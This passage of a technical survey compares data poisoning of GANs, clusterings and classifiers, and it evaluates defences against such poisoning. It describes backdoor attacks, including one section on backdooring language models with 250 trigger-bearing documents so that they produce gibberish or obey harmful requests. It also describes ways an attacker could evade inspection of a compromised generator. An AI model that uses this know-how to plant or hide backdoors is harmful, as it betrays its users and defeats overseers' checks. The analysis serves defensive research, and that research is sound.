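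### Constructed example: an association removes two of four groups

An attacker who uses associative poisoning doesn't need to insert anything unusual into the data. Suppose the clean data have two independent features, each present in half the records, so the records form four equal groups. With the largest possible association shift, $\delta = 0.25$, the groups change as follows.

| Features present | Clean data | Poisoned data |
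|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| First only | 25% | 0% |
| Second only | 25% | 0% |
| Both | 25% | 50% |

Each feature still occurs in half the records. A GAN that exactly copies the poisoned data produces two groups, and an analyst who chooses the number of clusters from its output will choose two. Two clusters can match only two of the four true classes, so ACC on clean data is at most 50%.

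The attacker has to replace half the training set to achieve this. The example also depends on the two features determining the clusters. K-means on raw pixels might group faces by background or lighting, and then an association between lipstick and an open mouth would hardly affect the clusters. Mohus, Li and Yang note that the attacker has to choose features relevant to the model's task.

This effect could disappear entirely if the GAN learned the correlation only partly. In the experiment with high cheekbones and male faces, the GAN's output had about half the correlation of the training data. The same reduction here would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.5, and the output would contain 37.5% of each favoured group and 12.5% of each of the other two. All four groups would still be present, so if they were well separated, k-means with $k = 4$ could find the correct centres and ACC could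 stay at 100%.

ClusterGAN would be more sensitive to the same partial change. Its four codes each produce 25% of the output, so a group of 37.5% is too large for one code. If the images were split exactly by the codes' probabilities, a third of the clean images in each favoured group would be assigned to the wrong code, and ACC would be at most 83%. The same poisoned GAN output could cause no errors in k-means but many errors in clusters taken from the latent code.

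Mode dropping would help the attacker, because a GAN is most likely to miss the groups that the attack has made smaller. Mishra and colleagues show a GAN that completely missed one of two clusters when trained on clean data with an 80:20 split. If a GAN dropped both 12.5% groups, only two groups would remain and the 50% limit would apply again, even though the attack alone had not fully removed the dropped groups from the output.

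### An experiment that would measure the link

MNIST would be a practical choice for a first experiment, because it has ten nearly equal classes and ClusterGAN has a published score on it. The experimenter would set aside clean, labelled images for testing and train the GANs on the rest, with and without poison. Planted images would replace randomly chosen clean ones, so that the training set stays the same size.

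For clusters fitted to synthetic samples, the experiment needs four conditions. The letters in the table stand for ACC on the clean test images.

| | Clusters fitted to the training data | Clusters fitted to the GAN's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | $a$ | $b$ |
| Poisoned training data | $c$ | $d'$ |

The difference $a-b$ is the damage the GAN does without an attacker. CTGAN's errors on clean tables suggest that this damage may be large. The difference $a-c$ is the damage the poison does without a GAN, and $b-d'$ is the damage it does through one. The GAN has filtered out part of the attack if $b-d'$ is smaller than $a-c$, and has amplified the attack if $b-d'$ is larger. ClusterGAN needs no separate clustering step, so the comparison there is between models trained on clean data and models trained on poisoned data.

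ACC alone wouldn't show why the clusters had changed. A classifier trained on both clean and planted images could count the poisoned images from each GAN and from each of ClusterGAN's codes, which would test the assumption that poison concentrates in one code. Repeating the clustering with several algorithms and numbers of clusters would show how much of the damage depends on the analyst's choices.

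The number of training runs matters because GANs vary from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation of ACC between runs is 0.05 (an assumed value) and poisoning lowers ACC by the smallest amount that the ten-code example predicts. An experimenter would need roughly 4 runs per condition with 10% poison, 18 with 5% and 470 with 1% to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level. The experimenter should report every run, since keeping only the one with the best score on labelled data, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, could discard the runs in which the attack worked.

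## Poisoning generative models compared with poisoning classifiers

Researchers have poisoned classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, far more often than GANs. Their results may not apply to GANs, because a classifier learns a boundary between classes, while a GAN learns the whole data distribution. The same poisoned data can therefore ruin one model without harming the other.

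### The attacker's problem has two levels

An attacker who plants points in a classifier's training set wants the trained classifier to make mistakes on clean data. As an optimisation problem, this is

$$\max_{S_p}\; L(S_{\mathrm{clean}};\,w^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^* = \arg\min_{w} L(S_{\mathrm{tr}}\cup S_p;\,w)$$

where $S_p$ is the set of planted points, $S_{\mathrm{tr}}$ the honest training data, $S_{\mathrm{clean}}$ a set of clean examples, $w$ the classifier's weights and $L$ its loss, which is high when it makes mistakes. The condition on the right is ordinary training. The attacker chooses only $S_p$ and has to anticipate what training will do with it.

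The two-point data from the theory section give a case simple enough to solve by hand. Label the points at −2 "left" and those at +2 "right", and let the classifier give each new point the label whose average is nearer. The attacker adds 10% poison at a distance $d$ to the right of 0 and labels it "left". Training then puts the "left" average at

$$\frac{0.45\times(-2)+0.1d}{0.55}$$

With poison at $d = 6$, the "left" average moves from −2 to −0.55 and the boundary moves from 0 to 0.73, but no clean point changes sides. When $d$ exceeds 20, the "left" average passes the "right" one and the classifier labels every clean point "right", so any such $d$ is the attacker's best choice. If a filter removed everything outside the range from −2 to +2, no choice of $d$ would cause any errors.

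| Attack | Classifier's accuracy on clean data | Output of an ideal GAN without labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% poison at 6, labelled "left" | 100% | 10% at 6 |
| 10% poison at 30, labelled "left" | 50% | 10% at 30 |
| Labels swapped on 60% of each group | 0% | Unchanged |

A classifier can tolerate a good deal of poisoned training data without making an error and then fail abruptly as more is added, whereas an ideal GAN reproduces poisoned points in proportion to their share of the training data, starting with the first one.

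The same problem for a GAN looks harder, because the lower level is itself a contest between two networks:

$$\max_{Q}\; \mathrm{TV}(P,G^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad G^* = \arg\min_G\max_D V(D,G)$$

where $V$ is the GAN's objective on the contaminated data. For an ideal GAN, though, the answer to the lower level is known in advance: $G^*$ is the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$. The harm is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, and any poison that doesn't overlap with the honest data achieves the maximum. The attacker has nothing to search for. This fits the experiments with decoys, where optimising the planted images added little to the damage that plain bad images did. It holds only for an attacker who wants general damage, measured by total variation.

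### pGAN, a GAN that makes poison for classifiers

In the 2010s, researchers solved the two-level problem for simple classifiers, but their methods required too much computation for deep networks. Each time the attacker moved a planted point, they had to retrain the classifier or calculate how its trained weights would have changed. The resulting points also tended to lie far from the genuine data, where a filter could remove them. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) proposed pGAN, an approximation that needs less computation, in which the attacker uses a GAN to poison a classifier.

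pGAN has three networks. The generator makes poison that carries a label chosen by the attacker, such as "5". The discriminator tries to tell the poison from genuine images with that label. The third network, a stand-in for the victim's classifier, trains on a mixture of genuine images and poison. Together they solve

$$\min_{G}\max_{D,C}\; \alpha V(D,G)+(1-\alpha)W(C,G)$$

$$W(C,G) = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[L_C(G(z))]-(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[L_C(x)]$$

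Here $V$ is the usual GAN objective for the chosen class, $L_C$ is the classifier's loss and $\lambda$ is the share of poison in the stand-in classifier's training. The classifier increases $W$ by fitting the mixture well, while the generator reduces it by producing images that the classifier can't fit.

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between stealth and damage. At $\alpha = 1$, pGAN is an ordinary conditional GAN and its output is harmless. At $\alpha = 0$, the discriminator has no effect on the generator, which may produce obvious outliers. For most of their experiments, Muñoz-González and colleagues updated the discriminator and the classifier four times for each generator update. They also recommend setting $\lambda$ higher than the fraction of poisoned data the attacker plans to use, because with little poison in the training mixture, the classifier's signal is too weak and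 the generator learns mainly to evade detection.

One weakness of the approximation is that the generator raises the classifier's loss on the poison, while the attacker wants a high loss on clean data. An image labelled "5" that the classifier can't fit will often look like a 3, and training on it will often push the boundary the wrong way, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

The first test of the attack used only the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, with the poison labelled "5". Before training, a filter removed images that were too far from trusted examples, with a threshold that kept 95% of the genuine images. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 40% poison, the classifier's error rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. The filter removed a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images, because the generator avoids the unusual handwriting found in genuine data. The attack did less harm on sneakers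 and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, even though they were harder to tell apart without poison, with an error of 4.75%.

In this test, poisoned images replaced genuine 5s to keep the classes equal in size, so when they made up 40% of the training set, they were 80% of the images labelled "5".

In a second test, which used all ten digits, the attacker aimed only to make the classifier label 3s as 5s. With 4% poison, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%. Since 5s are about a tenth of the data, roughly 40% of the images labeled 5 must have been poison. The overall error hardly changed, because a rise of 12 percentage points in the error on 3s, about a tenth of the test images, adds only about 1.2 points to the total.

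Muñoz-González and colleagues also compared pGAN with label-flipping, restricted to images that would look plausible under the wrong label. pGAN did more damage and raised only the type of error the attacker wanted, while label-flipping raised both types. These are worst-case results, because the attacker knew the victim's data and model and could set the labels. *Learning to Confuse* (2019) used a similar design, in which a network makes small changes to training images and is trained against an imaginary victim classifier to find the most harmful changes.

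### What changes when the victim is a GAN

Many of pGAN's images were blends of a 3 and a 5, and they harmed the classifier because they were labeled "5". An unconditional GAN receives no labels, so it would only learn to draw more digits halfway between 3 and 5. That might matter little to someone who wants pictures of digits, but the extra digits could form a bridge that causes single linkage to merge two clusters.

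Zhao and colleagues divide attacks on deep networks into those that change labels, those that change inputs but keep the labels, and those that change both. Changing only the labels has no effect on an unconditional GAN, which trains without them, and some attacks that keep the labels also lose their purpose. In a feature collision, the attacker plants a correctly labelled image whose internal representation in the network matches that of a particular test image, so that the classifier gives the test image the wrong class. This attack has no purpose against an ordinary GAN, which does not take in test images or classify them.

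Training set size also affects classifiers and GANs differently. When Muñoz-González and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images while keeping the poison at 20%, the gap between poisoned and clean classifiers shrank. More data makes the decision boundary more stable. An ideal GAN gets no such benefit, because 20% of its output will be poison however large the training set is.

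Someone who owns a classifier can test it on clean, labelled examples that it did not train on. This catches broad damage, though the 4% attack shows how a targeted one can hide in the overall figure. A table of which digits the classifier confuses with which would have revealed it. GANs have no equivalent single test. FID requires a clean reference set and can miss a change in how features occur together, and a user who wanted to check for such changes directly would face a long list. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* ranks attacks by what a simple detector would have to know about the clean data. For data with 40 yes-or-no features, it would need 40 frequencies to check single features, 780 to check every pair and 9,880 to check every group of three. (The paper says that the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. By its own formula, the cost of checking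 pairs grows only with the square, although the power rises with the size of the groups.)

Training also differs. Each poisoned example changes a classifier's weights directly, and its label stays the same throughout. In a GAN, poison affects the generator only through the discriminator. The discriminator rewards the generator for copying the poison, but this reward shrinks as the generator begins to do so. The discriminator may never learn to detect rare poison, but if it comes to rely on the poison, the rest of its feedback to the generator can be spoiled, as in Jin and Li's federated GAN.

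### One attack on both kinds of model

Chaudhury, Roy and colleagues (2021) make the most direct comparison in *Adversarial Training Time Attack Against Discriminative and Generative Convolutional Models*, using the same few-pixel attack on classifiers and on a GAN. A chapter with the same title in Chaudhury's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Generalization in Neural Networks for Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), describes the design and reports the numerical results.

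The attacker chooses a few pixels for each class and sets them to a fixed colour in every training image of that class. For example, every airplane image might get a red dot in one place and every cat image a green dot in another. A classifier can then reach almost 100% accuracy on its training images using only the dots, but it fails on clean images, which have none.

Chaudhury used an evolutionary search to find the most harmful dots. The search proposes a set of patterns, trains a small classifier from scratch on each, measures how badly each classifier does on clean images, and moves its next proposals towards the patterns that did the most harm. Unlike pGAN, this method actually solves both levels of the problem, but it requires training many networks.

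The dots were then used against larger classifiers and against a VAE-GAN, which combines a GAN with an autoencoder and can therefore reconstruct a given image. The classifier in the table is ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image network, and its scores are averages over three runs. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely the VAE-GAN's reconstructions match the originals, and higher values mean a closer match. A dash means the dissertation gives no figure.

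| Pixels set in each image | Classifier accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Classifier accuracy, SVHN | GAN PSNR, CIFAR-10 | GAN PSNR, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5% | 93.5% | – | – |
| 1 | 33.3% | 31.3% | 14.42 dB | 16.20 dB |
| 2 | 25.5% | 14.9% | – | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 9.3% | – | – |
| 10 | – | – | 11.06 dB | 13.49 dB |

With five pixels chosen by the search, the classifiers did little or no better than guessing among ten classes. When the pixels instead followed a simple rule from earlier work, accuracy on SVHN fell only to 91.8%. Classifiers trained with plain stochastic gradient descent were much less affected than those trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

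The evidence for the GAN is thinner. Its sample images reproduce the dots faithfully but lose the shapes and colours of the objects. The table gives no PSNR for clean training data, so it doesn't show how much damage a single pixel did, but it does allow a comparison between one pixel and ten. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, PSNR is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error, so on CIFAR-10 the error rose from about 0.036 with one pixel to 0.078 with ten. Getting ten pixels out of 1,024 completely wrong would add at most 0.010. At least three quarters of the extra error on CIFAR-10, and about half on SVHN, must therefore lie in the rest of the image.

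In theory, an ideal GAN would copy the altered images whole, with the dots in place and the objects intact. In the samples, though, the objects' shapes were still missing after 100 passes through the data. Chaudhury argues that the discriminator relies too heavily on the dots. That can't be the full explanation, because once the generator draws the dots correctly, they no longer distinguish real images from generated ones. The discriminator should then turn to other features, but training evidently got stuck.

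The same dots may also have harmed the two models for different reasons. They mislead a classifier because each dot predicts a class. The GAN's objective contains no classes, so the dots only mark an image as real to the GAN. Randomly placed dots might have worked just as well, but the GAN test, unlike the classifier tests, included no comparison with unoptimised pixels. The study shows that one attack can damage both kinds of model, but the amount of damage can't be compared because it was measured in accuracy for the classifier and in decibels for the GAN.

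### Are generative models harder to poison?

Whether a GAN or a classifier is easier to poison depends on the attacker's goal. For broad degradation, a GAN is in one sense the easier target, because unoptimised junk data is enough and a GAN has no decision boundary that can absorb a small amount of poison without visible effect. But the damage to a GAN stays proportional to the amount of poison. An ideal GAN trained on data with 4% poison still produces clean samples 96% of the time, while a classifier can pass a tipping point and fail on half of its inputs.

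The experiments suggest that targeted changes are easier to make to a classifier than to a generative model, but they do not show how much easier. pGAN needed 4% poison to make a classifier mistake one digit for another. The attack in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* had no significant effect on a GAN at 5% poison and a modest one at 10%. However, the pGAN attacker could set labels, while the other used only genuine images, which is a much tighter restriction.

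Backdoors in image generators have mostly required control of the training or paired data, which is the strongest argument that generative models are harder to poison than classifiers. But language models are also generative, and planted text alone can be enough to backdoor them.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. They tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in 24 combinations of number of poisoned documents, model size and amount of data, and ran each combination three times.

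The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It worked on every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the model with 13 billion parameters, compared with 0.0035% for the one with 600 million.

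Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They did not test whether backdoors planted at the start of training survive the safety training that normally follows. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

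A short calculation suggests why clean text doesn't dilute the poison. Suppose poisoned documents make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the training set, and a share $p$ of the clean documents happens to contain the trigger. Among all the documents with the trigger, the poisoned share is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p}$$

If the trigger never occurs in clean text, $p$ is 0 and the share is 100%, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If it is a phrase that occurs in 1% of clean documents, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01% would give a share of only 1%. The formula describes what an ideal model would learn, so it can't explain why 250 documents worked and 100 did not. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, because packing many poisoned samples into the same batch made each less effective.

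An attacker who can only plant training images has nowhere to put a trigger in an ordinary GAN, so the planted images make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of an ideal GAN's outputs, the same as their share of all the training data. If 250 of 50,000 training images are planted, the GAN reproduces them in one output out of 200. If the training set has 5 million images, it reproduces them in one out of 20,000.

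A GAN that takes a written description as input would be closer to a language model, because an attacker could caption the planted images with a phrase that appears nowhere else, and $p$ would again be 0. The number 250 would still not apply, because the poison would have to reach the generator through the discriminator, and a picture may take more or fewer examples to learn than a switch to gibberish.

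### Doses that can't be compared

The percentages in these studies measure different things.

| Attack | Victim | Dose | What the dose means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muñoz-González and colleagues | Classifier | 4% | Share of training images, or about 40% of one class |
| Chaudhury | Classifier and GAN | 100% | Share of training images, with as little as 0.1% of the pixels changed in each |
| *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* | GAN | 10% | Share of training images replaced, all with genuine ones |
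| Souly and colleagues | Language model | 0.00016% | Share of training text for the largest model |

A fairer test would train a classifier and a conditional GAN on the same poisoned images and labels, then train a second classifier on the GAN's output. The experimenter would test both classifiers on the same clean images and measure each one's drop in accuracy against the same model trained on clean data. Any difference between the two drops would show whether passing through the GAN had weakened or strengthened the poison's effect.

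## Tests of defences

A defence that copes with random contamination, such as stray digits in a set of photographs, may fail against poison designed to do harm. It may also stop a fixed attack, designed without the defence in mind, but fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plans around it. In the clustering experiments, Ward's method looked much safer against poison made for another algorithm than against poison made for Ward's method. Researchers seem to have tested GAN defences mostly against random contamination and fixed attacks.

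### Training objectives that can ignore part of the data

A Wasserstein GAN gives every training sample equal weight, so a few distant samples can have a large effect. Balaji and colleagues based a GAN on robust optimal transport, which lets training reduce the weight of some samples. A third network gives each training sample $x$ a weight $w(x)$, and the three networks train on

$$\min_{w,G}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim M}[w(x)D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

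where $M$ is the contaminated data and $D$ the critic. The weights can't be negative, must average 1, and must satisfy $\mathbb{E}[(w(x)-1)^2]\le B$. The budget $B$ limits how much of the data training can ignore. To discard poison that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the weights must be 0 on the poison and $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ on everything else, which requires

$$B=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

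For 10% poison, $B$ is about 0.11. Balaji and colleagues recommend this setting when the user knows $\varepsilon$. Suppose the user expects 5% poison and the true figure is 10%. The weights can then reduce the poison's share only to

$$\varepsilon-\sqrt{B\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\approx 0.031$$

so about 3% of the reweighted data is still poison. If the user has no estimate of $\varepsilon$, Balaji and colleagues suggest choosing the budget by performance on a validation set. That works only if the validation set is clean.

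In the CIFAR-10 test, the robust GAN's FID stayed roughly level as the share of planted digits or noise increased. It produced no obvious digits, and its weight network gave low weights to the digits and high weights to the photographs. *On Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) reports a similar result with a related objective. On contaminated MNIST, a generator trained with the standard objective produced blends of digits and noise, while one trained with the robust objective produced clean digits. The paper supports this result with sample images but gives no count. Both tests used random contamination that looked nothing like the uncontaminated data.

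The objective alone doesn't make the generator leave out the poison. A generator that can produce anything can bring the objective to zero by copying the poisoned data exactly, with all weights equal to 1, or by copying only the clean data, with the poison's weights at 0. It can also do so by matching any other reweighting within the budget. Which solution training reaches probably depends on which samples the generator learns first. Balaji and colleagues describe the weights as a measure of how hard each sample is to generate, so an adaptive attacker could try planting images that are easy to generate, such as simple shapes on a plain background.

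The same freedom can also cause the user to lose genuine data. In the two-point example, 45% of the data are at −2, 45% at +2 and 10% at 6. Discarding the points at 6 restores the clean data if they are poison, but removes a real cluster if they are patients with a rare disease. The training data are identical in the two cases, so no rule based only on the data can both keep the patients and remove the poison. Without the rare cluster, an analyst would find two groups instead of three, and ACC could be at most 90%. A budget large enough to discard 10% of the data could remove a whole digit from MNIST, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the set.

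Robust optimal transport would also miss poison close to the clean data. Extra copies of genuine images look like any other genuine images, and images swapped in to change only how features occur together are genuine too. Nearby poison was also the hardest to resist under the robust-estimation guarantees.

### Correcting labels and hardening the discriminator

*Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues, 2018) introduced RCGAN, which defends conditional GANs against false labels. It leaves the training labels unchanged and corrupts the generator's labels in the same way before the discriminator sees them. If 3s and 8s are equally common and someone has swapped 30% of their labels, RCGAN randomly swaps 30% of the generated labels too. The discriminator then compares two equally noisy sets, and the generator can match the data only by drawing the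 right digit for each label it receives.

If the generator draws the wrong digit in a share $g$ of cases and RCGAN swaps labels with probability $q$, the discriminator sees wrong pairs in a share

$$q+(1-2q)g$$

of cases. When the training data contain a share $q$ of wrong pairs, the best choice is $g=0$. If RCGAN assumes 30% but the true figure is 40%, then $g=0.25$, and a quarter of the images still have the wrong digit. An ordinary conditional GAN would get 40% wrong. At $q=0.5$ the labels carry no information about the digit and no correction is possible.

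With more than two classes, RCGAN needs a table of how often each label turns into each other label. A variant estimates this table during training. Thekumparampil and colleagues tested the method with random label noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10. RCGAN assumes that the chance of a label swap depends only on the image's class. An attacker could break this assumption by choosing which images to relabel, for example only the 3s with nearly closed loops. RCGAN also does not defend against planted or altered images with correct labels.

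Rob-GAN, from a 2019 paper of the same name by Liu and Hsieh, strengthens the discriminator. During training, an attack algorithm slightly alters the real images to mislead the discriminator as much as possible, and the discriminator learns from the altered versions. Liu and Hsieh reported that training was faster, the generated images were better, and the discriminator was harder to fool with such changes.

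Rob-GAN is not a general defence against poisoning, because its discriminator still treats every training image as real. If 10% of the training set is poison, the generator is trained to copy it, as in an ordinary GAN. The method could conceivably weaken decoys that depend on fine pixel changes. Testing this would require training Rob-GAN on a set containing such decoys, ideally ones optimised against a Rob-GAN discriminator.

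### Inspecting a finished generator

Someone who downloads a generator can look for a backdoor in its code, its weights or its output. Rawat and colleagues tested two ways to inspect the output of the compromised generators. One is the earlier check of a million ordinary samples. The other uses gradient descent to search for a latent code that produces the attacker's target, the devil's face. The table gives the squared distance between the target and the closest image each method found. A value near zero means the inspection exposed the backdoor.

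| Generator | MNIST, million samples | MNIST, search | CIFAR-10, million samples | CIFAR-10, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 821 | 1,078 | 263 |
| BAAAN | 1,824 | 0.08 | 337 | 0.22 |
| Compromised from the start | 882 | 0.10 | 857 | 0.51 |
| Finished generator, altered | 1,814 | 0.002 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| Finished generator, enlarged and altered | 1,814 | 816 | 1,078 | 363 |

The search exposed three of the four attacks on both datasets, while sampling exposed none. The search had a large advantage because Rawat and colleagues gave it the target image, whereas a real inspector would have to guess what the attacker had hidden.

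The search failed on the enlarged generators, probably because the gradients leading to the added part had almost vanished. Rawat and colleagues devised a better search for this case, but it requires knowing which weights the attacker added. An adaptive attacker could also weaken the gradients on purpose.

Inspecting the weights works better on the enlarged generators, at least the small ones, because the attack leaves large blocks of zeros between the original and added parts. In the attack on StyleGAN, however, the added layer looked normal and increased the number of parameters by 18%, which Rawat and colleagues considered too little to raise immediate suspicion. They concluded that only the search could find that backdoor.

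The inspector also needs access to the model itself. An attacker could put a simple switch in front of two generators, one clean and one that produces the target, and send only the trigger to the second. Anyone who reads the program will notice the switch, but a customer who can only request images over the internet could request any number of them without finding it, provided that ordinary latent codes never match the trigger.

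An easy precaution is for users to generate their own random numbers securely. An attacker who supplies an example script with the model can fix the random number generator's starting state, which makes the codes predictable, and then choose one of them as the trigger.

Sampling is much more useful when the attacker has only planted images. If 5% of the output is poisoned, a batch of 100 samples has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. The inspector still has to recognise it, and with associative poisoning no individual image looks wrong.

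### Do classifier defences fail on GANs?

Mohus and Li state in their review that fine-pruning and activation clustering, two defences developed for classifiers, do not work against poisoning of generative models such as GANs. They base this on Ding and colleagues' study of image-restoration and translation models.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that seem unimportant on clean data and then retrains the network on clean data. Ding and colleagues tried it on the raindrop-removal model that turned red traffic lights green. Image quality fell as they removed more neurons. Pruning changed the hidden behaviour but did not remove it. The pruned model could turn a red light black instead of green, which is still dangerous in a car, so the defence failed for this use.

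Activation clustering records how a hidden layer responds to each training sample and uses k-means to divide the responses into two groups, one of which should contain the poisoned samples. The groups can be easy to separate in a poisoned classifier, because the network has to assign poisoned images to the wrong class, but a restoration model has no classes. Ding and colleagues found about half of the poisoned samples in each group, no better than chance, and two other ways of plotting the responses didn't separate poisoned from clean samples either. The method also needed 40 gigabytes of memory for only 800 training pairs. Ding and colleagues do not say which of their models they used for this test.

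The review's statement therefore goes beyond what the original experiments tested. The fine-pruning test covers one model, which trains with a discriminator but takes a photograph as input. The test doesn't show how fine-pruning affects a GAN that starts from random codes.

Rawat and colleagues tried pruning on that kind of GAN and got a more encouraging result. They ran 10,000 ordinary codes through each compromised MNIST generator and switched off the half of the first layer's outputs that responded least. This spoiled the devil's face in three of the four generators and changed their ordinary digits only a little, but the backdoor in the fourth, made with BAAAN, survived. When given the trigger, two of the three disrupted generators produced a damaged face, and only the enlarged generator produced a digit again.

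They also trained a new generator to imitate each compromised one on ordinary codes, without using the trigger. When given the trigger, the copies produced images at the following squared distances from the target.

| Generator imitated | Distance from the devil's face |
|---|---|
| Compromised from the start | 980 |
| BAAAN | 1,418 |
| Finished generator, altered | 2,304 |
| Finished generator, enlarged and altered | 2,314 |

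The closest of a million samples from the clean generator was 1,820 from the target. The first two copies are closer than that, so they seem to have kept some trace of the target. These results come from small generators of handwritten digits, and Rawat and colleagues call them preliminary, but they are enough to show that the claim "pruning fails on GANs" is too broad.

The outcomes probably differ because some hidden tasks share more neurons with the ordinary task than others. Changing a light to green while cleaning up a photograph may use many of the same neurons as the cleaning. Producing one fixed icon from one code can depend on neurons that do little else. Neither kind of pruning would help with ordinary planted images or with associative poisoning, where the unwanted output is part of the generator's normal behaviour. Retraining on clean data could help there, but a user with enough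 clean data could train a new GAN on it instead.

Ding and colleagues suggested training restoration models on small random crops instead of whole photographs. A trigger would then work only if it was close to the object it was meant to change, where an inspector would notice it more easily. In their preliminary tests, they could still plant hidden tasks in some models without much more poison.

### Screening the data for associations

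In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), Mohus, Li and Yang argue that existing defences would miss their attack because those defences look for unusual neurons or unusual individual samples. They propose calculating the mutual information of every pair of labelled features and flagging the pairs with extreme values. The defender would then make each flagged pair independent by resampling or relabelling the data, or by carrying out the attack in reverse. They did not test this proposal, so its error rates are unknown.

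Figures from their own study suggest that the error rates could be high. In the clean CelebA data, high cheekbones and male have a mutual information of 0.03. Suppose an attacker takes two independent features, each present in half the images, and replaces 10% of the set. The correlation rises to 0.2, but the mutual information is only

$$\tfrac12\left[1.2\ln 1.2+0.8\ln 0.8\right]\approx 0.02$$

A threshold low enough to flag the attack would also flag the honest pair. Mohus, Li and Yang acknowledge this problem and note that some genuine associations may be stronger than malicious ones.

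The screening would also miss an attacker who removes a real association. Replacing about 12% of CelebA's images would make the features "high cheekbones" and "male" independent. Their mutual information would then be zero, as it probably is for many unpoisoned pairs. If the defender flags this genuine association in the clean data and enforces independence, the proposed repair produces the same feature proportions as the attack. Repairing several pairs can also shrink the dataset considerably.

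Missing labels are another obstacle. CelebA has labels for 40 features, but many image collections have none, and an attacker can choose a feature nobody has labelled, such as background colour. An adaptive attacker could also change a combination of three features while leaving every pair unchanged, as in the earlier example where FID stayed at zero.

A small trusted dataset would make the check more useful, and Mohus, Li and Yang suggest adding one or asking an expert to review the flagged pairs. With a trusted dataset, the defender could look for associations that differ between the two datasets and ignore those that are strong in both. With 1,000 trusted images, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.03, so a shift of 0.4 would be obvious. A shift of 0.1 would be about three standard errors, but among CelebA's 780 pairs, roughly one unpoisoned pair would differ by that much by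 chance. An expert could reasonably check a list that short. Filters that examine images one at a time, such as the one Rudavskyy and Miri tested on decoys, cannot detect this attack.

### Clustering methods that resist poison

An analyst who can't inspect the GAN or its training data can still choose a more robust clustering method. One established option is trimmed k-means, which leaves out a fixed share of the points. It chooses the centres and the omitted points together so that the remaining points lie as close as possible to their centres.

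In the two-point example with 10% poison, trimming 10% solves the problem, but trimming only 5% helps much less. Putting the remaining poison in a cluster with the group at +2 adds $0.045(d-2)^2$ to the clustering objective, while merging the true groups adds about 3.4. The distance beyond which the groups merge therefore rises only from 8.6 to 10.7. As with robust optimal transport, the analyst has to know roughly how much poison to expect.

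An adaptive attacker can make trimming discard a genuine cluster. Suppose 40% of the data lie around −2, 40% around +2 and 10% around 6, all with the same small spread, and the attacker plants identical copies of one point at 20 as the last 10%. The analyst correctly expects three clusters and trims 10%. Identical points lie exactly on their centre, so keeping the poison adds nothing to the total within-cluster spread, whereas keeping the rare cluster would increase it. The method therefore discards the rare cluster and gives the poison a centre of its own. The rare points are then assigned to the cluster at +2, and ACC on the clean data drops to 89%. A check for duplicates would catch this version, but slightly varied copies would have nearly the same effect.

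Trimming can't repair the other kinds of damage either. If the GAN has shifted its whole output or lost a group, the synthetic data contain no outliers to remove. Trimmed k-means also doesn't help ClusterGAN, whose clusters come from its latent code and encoder.

For other clustering methods, Mohus and Li found few defences, some only theoretical. One study prevented an attack from merging clusters by reducing important features to yes-or-no values and keeping numeric values for secondary ones. The yes-or-no values limit how precisely an attacker can place a bridging point, but they also discard detail the clustering might need.

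Yang, Deng and colleagues (2020) applied adversarial training to deep clustering in *Adversarial Learning for Robust Deep Clustering*. Their method looks for small changes to an image's internal features that would move it to another cluster, then trains the network to keep the original and altered versions together. In tests on two image datasets, this made the clusters more stable and improved them on clean data. Mohus and Li report mixed results for adversarial training of clustering more generally, since it can lower overall accuracy.

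The changes in these tests came from an attack chosen in advance, and the method resists small changes to individual images. If a poisoned GAN has already caused the network to put 3s and 8s in the same cluster, this training would reinforce that grouping.
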